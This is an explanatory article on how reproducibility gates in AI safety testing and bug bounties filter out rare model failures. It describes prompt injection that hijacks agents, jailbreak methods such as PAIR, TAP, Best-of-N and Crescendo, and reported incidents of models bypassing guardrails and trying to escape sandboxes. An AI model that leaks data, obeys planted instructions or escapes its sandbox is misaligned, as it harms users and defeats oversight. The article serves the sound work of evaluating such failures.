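# Reproducibility gates and rare failures in AI safety evaluation

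## What a reproducibility gate is and where such gates are used

A reproducibility gate is a rule in AI testing that a failure counts as a finding only if it recurs in a set share of repeated attempts. The practice comes from testing ordinary software, where the same input usually gives the same result. Language models generate text by random sampling, so the same input often gives different results, and some real failures appear only occasionally.

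Suppose a tester gives an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) access to a company inbox and asks it to sort the week's invoices. The agent sorts them, but also forwards a confidential contract to an outside address. The tester resets the inbox and gives the same instruction ten more times. All ten attempts are clean. Under the gate, the tester writes "could not reproduce" and closes the case, whether the tester misread the log the first time or the agent leaks a document about once in every twenty attempts. At that rate, ten clean repeats are more likely than not.

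### Why a failure may not come back

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. As T falls toward zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, while a higher T makes unlikely tokens more probable. Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but answers may still vary because tiny rounding differences on a shared server can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

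Agents add more variation. A web page can load differently, a search can return new results or a tool can time out, and the model's next step can change as a result. The developer may also have updated the model between the first sighting of a failure and the attempt to repeat it. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for other organizations, recommends in its *AI Bug Bounty* guide that organizations freeze non-critical updates while a program is open, so that researchers are not "testing moving targets." If a failure does not recur after an update, that result describes the new system and is only weak evidence about the old one.

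### Runs, judges and rates

A *run* is one generation by the model from one prompt, or one complete attempt at an agent task. A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. To *rerun* is to generate a new output from the same prompt. To *re-read* is to judge a stored output again. Re-reading can expose a misreading, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

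People often confuse two important probabilities. The *prompt-level rate*, which some papers call the elicitation probability, is the probability that one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behavior. The *failure rate* is the prompt-level rate averaged over a stated set of prompts. For m equally weighted prompts with prompt-level rates p₁ to pₘ, the failure rate is (p₁ + … + pₘ)/m.

Rerunning a prompt tests that prompt's own failure rate, which can differ from the average across prompts. If one prompt in a set of 100 triggers a leak in half its runs and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is 0.5 percent. The average is also 0.5 percent if every prompt triggers a leak in 0.5 percent of its runs. Ten reruns of the bad prompt in the first set will almost surely reproduce the leak, while ten reruns of any one prompt in the second set usually will not.

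A reproducibility gate is a *k-of-n rule*. After first seeing a failure, the tester reruns the prompt n times and accepts the failure only if at least k of those reruns also fail. The inbox tester would presumably have accepted a single repeat, so that gate was a 1-of-10 rule. A 10-of-10 rule would be far stricter. Many organizations publish neither number and ask only that a problem be "reproducible," so whoever handles the report chooses k and n.

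Such a rule can apply to reports from outsiders, the output of automated testing pipelines, or decisions to release a model. Only the rules for outside reports are public in any detail.

### OpenAI's 50 percent rule

The clearest public example is OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on March 25, 2026 and pays outside researchers for reporting ways to abuse its products. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) sets a reproducibility threshold for one kind of report, which it calls third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration. In a prompt injection of this kind, an attacker plants text where someone else's agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys the text as if its user had written it. To qualify, the text must "reliably hijack" the victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information, and the behavior "must be reproducible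 at least 50% of the time."

The 50 percent threshold applies to nothing else in the program. OpenAI states no rate for agents that perform disallowed actions on its own website at scale, outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning, or ways around account bans and anti-automation controls. It also states none for other potentially harmful actions by its agents, but a valid report of these must indicate "plausible and material harm." The public program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. The 50 percent test would not apply to the inbox agent, which leaked a contract with no attacker involved.

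It might face a vaguer requirement, because the program runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd under a general condition that issues be consistently reproducible, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the top reward for such issues at $7,500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an exception under which OpenAI will accept an exploit that works only some of the time if its impact is high and the researcher can show it did not succeed by chance. The post applies the 50 percent threshold to every submission, which is broader than OpenAI's own wording. It is unclear how the exception relates to the threshold. For example, a prompt injection that works 20 percent of the time and empties a bank account fails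 the threshold but might still qualify under the exception.

OpenAI's sentence also doesn't specify the number of reruns. One success in two reruns and 50 in 100 both meet a 50 percent threshold, but an attack that works one time in five has a 36 percent chance of meeting it with two reruns and almost no chance with 100. Attacks with success rates in that range are not unusual. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in one setting without safeguards.

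The 50 percent wording in the announcement has not changed since the launch. In November 2026, OpenAI revised its separate bounty for security vulnerabilities in its software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes higher payments and a multiplier for high-quality reports. It also reports OpenAI's reasoning that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and develop a fix. The article mentions no change to the safety program's threshold.

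### Rules at other developers and platforms

The 50 percent figure may come from conventional security work. According to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, many traditional bounty programs want an exploit that works at least half the time. Most other AI bounties have not written down such a figure.

Under the policy it posted on HackerOne in May 2026, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that is "not detailed enough to reproduce the issue." This condition mainly concerns the write-up, so a researcher could arguably meet it with clear steps and a note that they work one time in ten. Anthropic also wants a working proof of concept but doesn't specify how often it has to work. The policy covers infrastructure and code. For jailbreaks and other problems with model behavior, Anthropic gives an email address and asks for enough detail to replicate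 the issue, again without specifying a rate.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant and pays up to $30,000 or occasionally more, requires a vulnerability to be "reproducible on the latest, fully patched version" of the product. Microsoft sets the same condition for the Copilot in its Microsoft 365 office software. Microsoft can therefore reject a valid finding if an update has made the failure rarer without removing it and staff don't see it when they rerun the prompt a few times. However, Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which identifies the chat where the problem occurred and presumably lets staff re-read the original output.

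Mozilla's 0DIN program pays for reports of vulnerabilities in models from many companies. Under terms updated in October 2026, its staff try to validate each report within two weeks, but the terms don't set a share of reruns that must succeed. The percentages in 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* score the content of an output, not how often an attack works. In the copyright test, for example, a researcher passes if the model's response overlaps at least 80 percent with a reference passage from the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter novel. A jailbreak that worked once in fifty tries could therefore pass with that one output.

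Some jailbreak bounties instead require a jailbreak to work across many questions or topics. The top prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) went to a single prompt that could get the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions in a set, with smaller awards possible for partial wins. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for a jailbreak that "consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures across many topics." These are not strictly reproducibility gates, because they test the jailbreak on different questions instead of repeating the same one. An unreliable jailbreak is still less likely to succeed, since every extra question is another chance to fail.

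How staff apply a rule matters as much as its text. GitHub, the code-hosting company, urges researchers to build a working proof of concept before they submit a report. In a case that ThreatCluster reposted, GitHub closed a report about its coding agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened the report and paid $500.

### Inside the laboratories

An automated pipeline makes a gate easy to add. In a simple design, one model writes thousands of test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge model flags suspicious outputs. Judges make mistakes, so an engineer might have a script rerun each flagged prompt five times and forward only those that fail at least three times, possibly leaving the rest unreviewed.

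It is not publicly known whether laboratories commonly build their pipelines this way. The closest thing to a public example is OpenAI's Defense Factory, where, according to Pogorelec, engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. Most software flaws can be reproduced on demand, so this work is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles a model that misbehaves once.

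Even less is public about release decisions. A gate at that stage would mean that only a repeatable failure could delay a launch, and no developer appears to have published such a rule. It would differ from a ceiling on the failure rate because it would exclude unrepeated failures from the count, whereas a ceiling counts every failing run.

Unwritten gates may well matter more than written ones. If a busy team sees an alarming transcript, reruns the prompt three times without seeing the behavior again, and moves on, it has applied a 1-of-3 rule, which requires a failure to recur at least once in three reruns. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

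### Where the discarded cases go

Gates obscure how many suspected failures were filtered out, although a person who submits a report will often hear back (Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days). If a developer publishes the result "no confirmed failures in 5,000 prompts," a reader cannot tell whether the judge flagged nothing or flagged forty outputs that did not recur on rerun.

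Bounty tallies have the same gap, because they count rewards and leave out rejected reports. OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. For the safety program, the Effective Altruism Forum post counted six rewards and complained that OpenAI does not disclose which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation for so few rewards is that the products are already mostly robust, but also considers two others: too few people know of the program, or OpenAI defines eligible findings narrowly to save money. A list of rejected reports, with the success rate each researcher observed, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would still be incomplete, because a researcher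 whose prompt injection works one time in five may read the 50 percent rule and decide not to send the report.

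## How a confirmation rule filters failures by their frequency

A researcher whose prompt injection works one time in five can expect a rejection under a 50 percent rule. If staff rerun the attack ten times and require at least five successes, it will pass only 3.3 percent of the time. The same calculation works for any rule that requires k successes in n runs and shows how steeply the chance of passing falls as a failure becomes rarer.

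### The chance of passing

Suppose a prompt has a prompt-level rate of p, the reruns are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. Any particular sequence of n reruns with j failures and n − j clean runs has probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) such sequences, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The failure passes if j is at least k, so its chance of passing is the sum over those values of j:

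P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k to n

If one repeat is enough, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because the failure passes unless every rerun is clean. If every rerun has to fail, it simplifies to pⁿ.

The table applies the formula to five rules. The 1-of-3 rule is the busy team's informal check, and 5-of-10 is one way to apply a 50 percent threshold.

| Prompt-level rate | 1-of-3 | 1-of-10 | 3-of-5 | 5-of-10 | 10-of-10 |
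|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 94.2% | 99.4% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 5.8% | 3.3% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 5-of-10 rule keeps nearly every failure with a rate of 80 percent and drops nearly every one with a rate of 20 percent. A failure with a rate of 1 percent has about one chance in 41 million of passing. Even a failure with a rate of exactly 50 percent, which matches the rule's threshold, is dropped 38 percent of the time by chance.

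The 1-of-10 gate is the most lenient gate possible with ten reruns, but it still drops most failures that occur at a rate of 5 percent or less. It keeps a failure with a 1 percent rate only 9.6 percent of the time.

Extra reruns make a rare failure more likely to be confirmed only if k, the number of repeats required, stays fixed. Under a 1-of-n rule, a tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one repeat needs 14 reruns for a failure with a 20 percent rate, 59 for a 5 percent rate and 299 for a 1 percent rate. If the rule instead requires the failure to recur in a fixed share of reruns, extra reruns make confirmation less likely for any failure whose rate is below that share. A failure with a 40 percent rate passes a 5-of-10 rule 37 percent of the time but a 50-of-100 rule only 3 percent of the time.

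All these figures assume somebody has already seen the failure once. In a pipeline that runs each prompt once, the chance of that first sighting is p, so the chance that a failure on a given prompt reaches the report is p multiplied by P(pass). For small p, this is roughly C(n, k)pᵏ⁺¹. Under a 1-of-10 rule, that is about 10p², so a failure ten times rarer is about a hundred times less likely to reach the report. Under a 5-of-10 rule, it is about a million times less likely.

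A confirmation rule can make progress look better than it is. If a developer cuts the failure rate on every prompt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, users see a tenth as many failures, but the number of findings confirmed under a 1-of-10 rule drops by a factor of 96.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical customer-service models sometimes reveal another customer's address, each with a failure rate of 0.01 percent. In the concentrated model, one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the leak and the others never do. In the spread model, every prompt triggers the leak once in 10,000 runs. If customers make 100 million requests, drawn evenly from all the prompts, each model leaks about 10,000 addresses, give or take a couple of hundred, so counting leaks would not distinguish the models.

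Suppose the developer tests each model with a million single runs, every one on a different prompt. Each model leaks about 100 times. The developer then reruns every leaking prompt ten times. For the concentrated model, all ten reruns leak, so every leak passes whatever value of k the developer has chosen. For the spread model, each leaking prompt has only a 0.1 percent chance of leaking again in ten reruns. The developer will most likely report about 100 findings for the concentrated model and none for the spread model.

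Real failures will usually fall between these extremes. The next table keeps the overall failure rate at 0.01 percent and changes only how many prompts account for the failures. In every row, a million test runs produce about 100 leaks and 100 million uses produce about 10,000.

| Prompts that can leak | Prompt-level rate of those prompts | Leaks confirmed under 1-of-10 | Leaks confirmed under 5-of-10 |
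|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 100 | 62 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 89 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 65 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| All | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

The number of confirmed findings depends heavily on how concentrated the failures are, so two models with very different counts may do the same amount of harm.

A million runs is also far more than most public test sets provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight of them, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, a test of that size shows no failures 81 percent of the time. A developer who does see a leak in such a test may not see another, and if the leaks are thinly spread, the gate will almost certainly discard the only one found.

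Published results seldom contain enough detail to tell which pattern a model has. Kaur gives an example from the model card, or published test summary, for Anthropic's older model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. The only other detail in the card is that one of the prompts disrupted about half of its sampled responses. Half of five is two or three, so even for that prompt, a 3-of-5 rule could have either confirmed the failure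 or rejected it.

### What ten clean reruns rule out

A tester who writes "did not reproduce in ten runs" has learned something about the failure's rate, though less than the phrase suggests. If the prompt-level rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to turn a clean result into a limit on p is to find the rate at which that chance is exactly 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

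p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten reruns of a prompt produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 25.9 percent. A prompt with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of giving ten clean reruns, but one that fails about one time in four could plausibly do so. The probability that the true rate is below the bound depends on how likely the tester thought each rate was beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

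When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It gives 30 percent for ten runs, which is noticeably too high, and 10 percent for 30 runs, where the exact bound is 9.5 percent. Beyond 30 runs, the difference hardly matters. No failures in 5,000 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.06 percent.

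The method comes from ordinary statistics and has long been used in medicine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, traces such bounds to work from 1934 and 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the 1983 paper, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, with the warning that a risk can exist even when no events have been observed.

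Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply the exact formula to drug trials with very few patients. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. That may justify a larger trial, but seven patients are too few to show that the treatment prevents hearing loss altogether. A tester who closes a case after ten clean reruns has evidence of about the same strength.

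The ten reruns also leave out the run in which the failure first appeared. This is correct for estimating the prompt's failure rate, because the tester picked the prompt for having failed, and counting that run would make the estimate too high. However, if the first failure was real, the rate is above zero whatever the reruns show. Ten clean reruns are then consistent with a failure rate anywhere from just above zero to about 26 percent.

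Clean reruns are strong evidence that the first sighting was a mistake if a real failure would be frequent, but weak evidence if it would be rare. If the tester misread the log and the prompt never fails, ten clean reruns are certain. If the failure is real and happens half the time, the chance of ten clean reruns is one in 1,024. If it is real but happens 1 percent of the time, the chance is 90 percent, so the result barely favors one explanation over the other. Kaur finds the same pattern for whole test sets. In one of the paper's examples, 520 clean runs multiply the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent by 0.77, a small reduction.

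### When the rule of three holds

The rule of three requires independent runs, and what counts as independent depends on which rate the tester wants to bound. Ten separately sampled reruns of one prompt give a fair bound on that prompt's failure rate, but not on any other prompt's. At a temperature of zero, the reruns may be nearly identical, in which case ten provide little more information than one.

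Rerunning a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for testing many prompts when estimating the failure rate across all prompts. Suppose a developer tests the concentrated customer-service model on 100 prompts with ten runs each. Each prompt in that model either always leaks or never does, so the chance of seeing no leaks is 99 percent, the same as with one run each. With 1,000 different prompts, the chance is 90 percent. A developer who counts all 1,000 runs as n in the rule of three will claim an upper bound of 0.3 percent, but 100 prompts justify a bound no lower than 3 percent if the failures might be concentrated.

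Different prompts can overlap too, because test writers often produce many of them from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 5,000 prompts are equivalent to roughly 1,470 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result then rises from 0.06 to about 0.2 percent. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but such clustering always makes a clean result more likely and therefore less informative.

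The prompts must also resemble those that real users send. Otherwise, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

A reproducibility gate also invalidates the rule of three by changing the count that goes into it. The rule requires that no run failed, but a developer who reports "no confirmed failures in 5,000 prompts" has shown only that no failure repeated. A reader who applies the rule to that report will conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.06 percent. If the gate removed forty flagged outputs, the observed rate could be as high as 0.8 percent, more than thirteen times that bound, though some or all of the forty may be judging errors.

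### Which result has to repeat

A rule that demands the same result every time can expose rare failures or hide them, depending on which result has to repeat. Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google DeepMind launched on November 24, 2026, requires correct answers to repeat. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers, four for each prompt, are right.

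This lowers scores considerably. The five best models answer 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try but get credit for an average of only 85.8 percent of families. The weakest of the 18 models gets credit for 18.6 percent. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors of this size matter for long tasks because they compound. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 23-step task less than half the time.

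The scores also give a rough idea of how concentrated the errors are. According to Faisal, the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of single tries correctly and got credit for 92.4 percent of families. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only about 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must cluster. Wrong answers made up 2.2 percent of the total and all fell within the 7.6 percent of families that the model failed. It therefore got about 29 percent of the answers in those families wrong, or between four and five out of 16. Independent errors would have averaged just over one per failed family. Many of these errors would probably recur within ten reruns.

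Rare safety failures may not cluster as much. Most of the errors on the exam involve misreading images, and DeepMind chose its prompts in a way that favors concentrated errors. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which makes 20 attempts in all. A prompt that each model gets wrong 20 percent of the time would pass this filter 99 percent of the time, but one that each gets wrong 1 percent of the time would pass only 18 percent of the time.

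Kelly and colleagues also score the models with a common, more lenient measure called pass@4. It requires only one right answer in four attempts, so an error counts only if the model makes it every time. The five best models score 100 percent on this measure, although they fail about 14 percent of families under the strict rule.

The same reversal is possible in safety testing. If an evaluator calls a prompt safe only when all 16 answers are safe, one harmful answer is enough to fail it. If the evaluator instead calls a prompt unsafe only when all 16 answers are harmful, one refusal is enough to pass it, even if the other 15 answers give weapon instructions. A prompt that produces harmful answers half the time would almost certainly fail under the first rule, but under the second it would fail only about once in 65,536 tests. Even a prompt that produces harmful answers 95 percent of the time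 would pass under the second rule more often than not.

Words such as "consistent" and "reliable" don't make clear which kind of rule an evaluator means. DeepMind wants correct answers to be reliable, while OpenAI's bounty requires the attack to be reliable. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction one time in five. It would have a 97 percent chance of failing a test that requires all 16 runs to be safe. But if an attack had to work in at least 5 of 10 attempts to be accepted, a researcher who reported this one would also have a 97 percent chance of rejection.

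## The case for requiring that a failure repeat

Evaluators who discard failures that don't repeat usually know that some of those failures are real. They defend doing so on practical grounds. Judges make mistakes, suspected failures arrive faster than people can read them, engineers struggle to fix a fault they can't trigger, and an attack that works reliably does more damage than one that worked once by luck.

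### More reports than reviewers

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, had to read roughly 50 security reports in the first half of 2025 to find two or three real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about two reports were arriving each week. By early July, about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, while about 20 percent were "AI slop," or worthless machine-written text.

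Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site that covers free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl ended its bounty program.

Requiring a failure to repeat filters reports well when real flaws repeat easily. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 are genuine, the same share as at curl. If the gate accepts 90 percent of the genuine reports and, because checkers sometimes misread a result, 2 percent of the false ones, staff have 64 reports to read, 45 of them genuine. Only five of the 936 rejected reports are genuine.

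The result is much worse for failures that occur 1 percent of the time, because even a 1-of-10 rule accepts only about a tenth of them. Staff would read 24 reports, five of them real, and the other 45 real failures would be among the 976 rejected. Real failures would make up 4.6 percent of the rejected reports, compared with 5 percent of the original 1,000, so a rejection would be almost no evidence about whether a report was true.

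AI developers face a much larger backlog than curl did. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Some attempts had failed, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Mills's sources said developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs produces a huge number of incidents.

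At 15 minutes each, 20,000 incidents would take one full-time reviewer about two and a half years. A script can rerun them all without taking any of the reviewer's time, so a developer has good reason to want a gate. But a gate sorts incidents by how often they recur, not by how serious they are. According to Mills, Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs on adversarial tests that it could not solve from inside. If every run carried the same risk, a 1-of-10 rule would discard 86 percent of the attempts, even though each log shows what the model did.

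### How much a first review can remove

The size of the backlog can depend heavily on the reviewer, as it did in tests of Mjolnir, an AI system that looks for security bugs. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues tested it on firmware for a root of trust, the component that checks a computer's other software at startup (*MJOLNIR*, 2026). One set of AI agents proposes bugs, and another agent merges duplicates. A reviewing agent, instructed to be skeptical, then reads the source code and closes any finding that the code doesn't support. For each remaining finding, another agent tries to write a test that triggers the bug.

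When all the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the first review removed 46.9 percent of the findings that reached it. It removed 71.4 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The three models had proposed similar numbers of candidates in the same code, but an average run ended with about 23 findings still open with Argon, eight with Flash and one with Sonnet.

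These percentages show how much work a first filter can save, but not how many of the removed findings were real, because MacDonald and colleagues had no expert labels for them. They write that "closing a finding does not prove it false." In a separate test on known bugs, the first review with Flash wrongly closed seven of the 18 bugs the system had found.

In the first review, the agent reads code and doesn't rerun anything, so that review isn't a reproducibility gate either. Mjolnir's designers chose not to use the later reproduction step as a gate. If the system fails to trigger a bug, it normally leaves the finding open and marks it unverified, since the test setup may be unable to imitate the hardware. It closes the finding only if the attempt uncovers a reason the bug can't be exploited.

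### Consistency for Attack Success

Automated judges can give different verdicts on the same output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, measured how much this affects jailbreak results. They begin with a common disappointment, in which a published jailbreak method has an 80 percent success rate against a commercial model with safeguards, but a prompt made with it works in only five of ten attempts on an open model. That prompt would only just meet OpenAI's 50 percent threshold for prompt injections.

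They propose a stricter measure called *Consistency for Attack Success*, or CAS. For a given prompt, let rⱼ be 1 if the judge's verdict number j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. Then

CAS(r, k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

A single benign verdict makes the product zero, so an attack counts only if all k verdicts are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1. With k = 1, this is the success rate that most jailbreak papers report.

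Under a rule that requires all k verdicts on a prompt to be harmful, such as the 10-of-10 rule, a prompt passes with probability pᵏ if each verdict is independently harmful with probability p. Monteuuis and colleagues show that as k grows, the expected success rate approaches the share of prompts that succeed every time. If every prompt in a set succeeds 90 percent of the time, the success rate is 90 percent with one verdict, 35 percent with ten and almost zero with 100.

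The measure has two uses, which test different things. *CAS-gen* applies while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. The attacker sends a candidate prompt to the target model k times and keeps it only if the judge calls all k outputs harmful. *CAS-eval* applies after the search, when the judge gives k verdicts on a jailbreak the attacker has already chosen. This mainly means judging the same output again rather than rerunning the prompt.

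The experiments covered five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters: three Llama models from Meta, one Gemma from Google and one Granite from IBM. Two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, served as judges. The four attack methods were Best-of-N, which tries many altered copies of a request; PAIR and TAP, which have another model refine the request; and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns of conversation.

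Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate fell from 96 to 80 percent. The largest drop was for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the larger judge. PAIR still ranked first, TAP second and Best-of-N third. Because a stricter rule can never raise the score, the size of the drop is more informative than its direction.

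When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, every combination had the same success rate with ten verdicts as with one. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire fall in success rate. The result also implies that the ten verdicts must have concerned essentially the same output. One passage in the paper suggests that CAS-eval may generate new responses, but the target model's temperature was above zero, so new responses would sometimes have differed and a few would presumably have drawn a different verdict. The fall of 12 to 24 points is therefore evidence that judges are inconsistent, not that jailbreaks fail when an attacker tries them again.

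An example in the paper shows how an inconsistent judge can produce a fall of this size. Out of ten responses, seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge calls each borderline response harmful half the time. With one verdict per response, the success rate ranges from 70 to 100 percent and averages 85 percent. When ten verdicts must all be "harmful" for a response to count, each borderline response has one chance in 1,024 of counting, so the success rate is almost always 70 percent.

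The lower number is more stable, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that correctly recognizes a certain harmful output 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of giving it ten harmful verdicts in a row, yet Monteuuis and colleagues say that an output with mixed verdicts is borderline and should not count. Crescendo's success rate fell from 86 percent with the judge's temperature at zero to 32 percent with the temperature at 1 and ten harmful verdicts required. At zero, the judge always gives its most likely verdict, so the strict rule seems to have rejected many outputs that the same judge would call harmful more often than not. Evaluators can get stable verdicts with less computation by setting the judge's temperature to zero, although a judge that is wrong about an output will then be wrong every time.

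It is unclear how many prompts the study used. The results section mentions ten, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000 prompts and five random seeds, or 5,000 results. Ten prompts and five seeds would give only 50 results, each worth two percentage points, which would fit the fact that nearly all the percentages in the paper are even numbers. If the true number is 50, the published intervals are about ten times too narrow, and PAIR's 80 percent would have an interval of roughly 67 to 89 percent. The models also had fairly weak safety training, and Monteuuis and colleagues leave open whether commercial models would show the same effects.

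CAS-gen gave more encouraging results for supporters of a strict rule. Requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search raised the success rate under the later ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 points. A stricter rule leads to stronger attacks because a search that rejects one candidate tries another, up to 10,000 in Best-of-N. A gate in a safety evaluation, however, rejects a failure without looking for a replacement.

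### Why attackers value reliability

Monteuuis and colleagues also argue that a jailbreak that works across many queries is "strictly more dangerous" than one that succeeds once by chance. This is true if both cause the same harm when they work. A planted instruction that succeeds 80 percent of the time will hijack four times as many agents as one that succeeds 20 percent. Reliability matters even more to an attacker who expects only one attempt, perhaps because the victim would notice a failure and remove the malicious text.

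The argument supports fixing the reliable attack first and paying more for it, but not a gate that rejects the report of the weaker attack as if it never worked. A bounty could pay a smaller reward for the weaker attack instead. The difference between the two attacks also shrinks if the attacker can try again. The argument barely applies to failures without an attacker, such as when the inbox agent forwarded a contract on its own. Nobody chose that failure for its reliability, and a single leak may be enough to cause the damage.

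### Finding the cause and checking the fix

An engineer who can trigger a fault on demand can change one thing at a time and see which change stops it. With a rare fault, each comparison takes far more runs. Suppose a change halves the failure rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent significance level, an engineer needs about 55 runs of each version if the original rate was 50 percent, and about 4,700 if it was 1 percent. That many runs may be practical for short answers to a chat prompt, but not for an agent task that lasts several hours.

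It is just as hard to confirm that a fix worked. A few clean runs after a fix, like clean reruns after a first sighting, are good evidence if the failure used to be frequent but weak evidence if it was rare.

This is probably the best argument for a gate when an engineering team has to decide what to work on next. It is a weaker reason to leave a failure out of a safety report, because how hard a fault is to fix has no bearing on whether it happened. Engineers can also sometimes prevent the harm without finding the cause. After reading a single log, the inbox agent's developer could block the agent from sending attachments to outside addresses, and could test that block without waiting for another leak.

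### A habit from software testing

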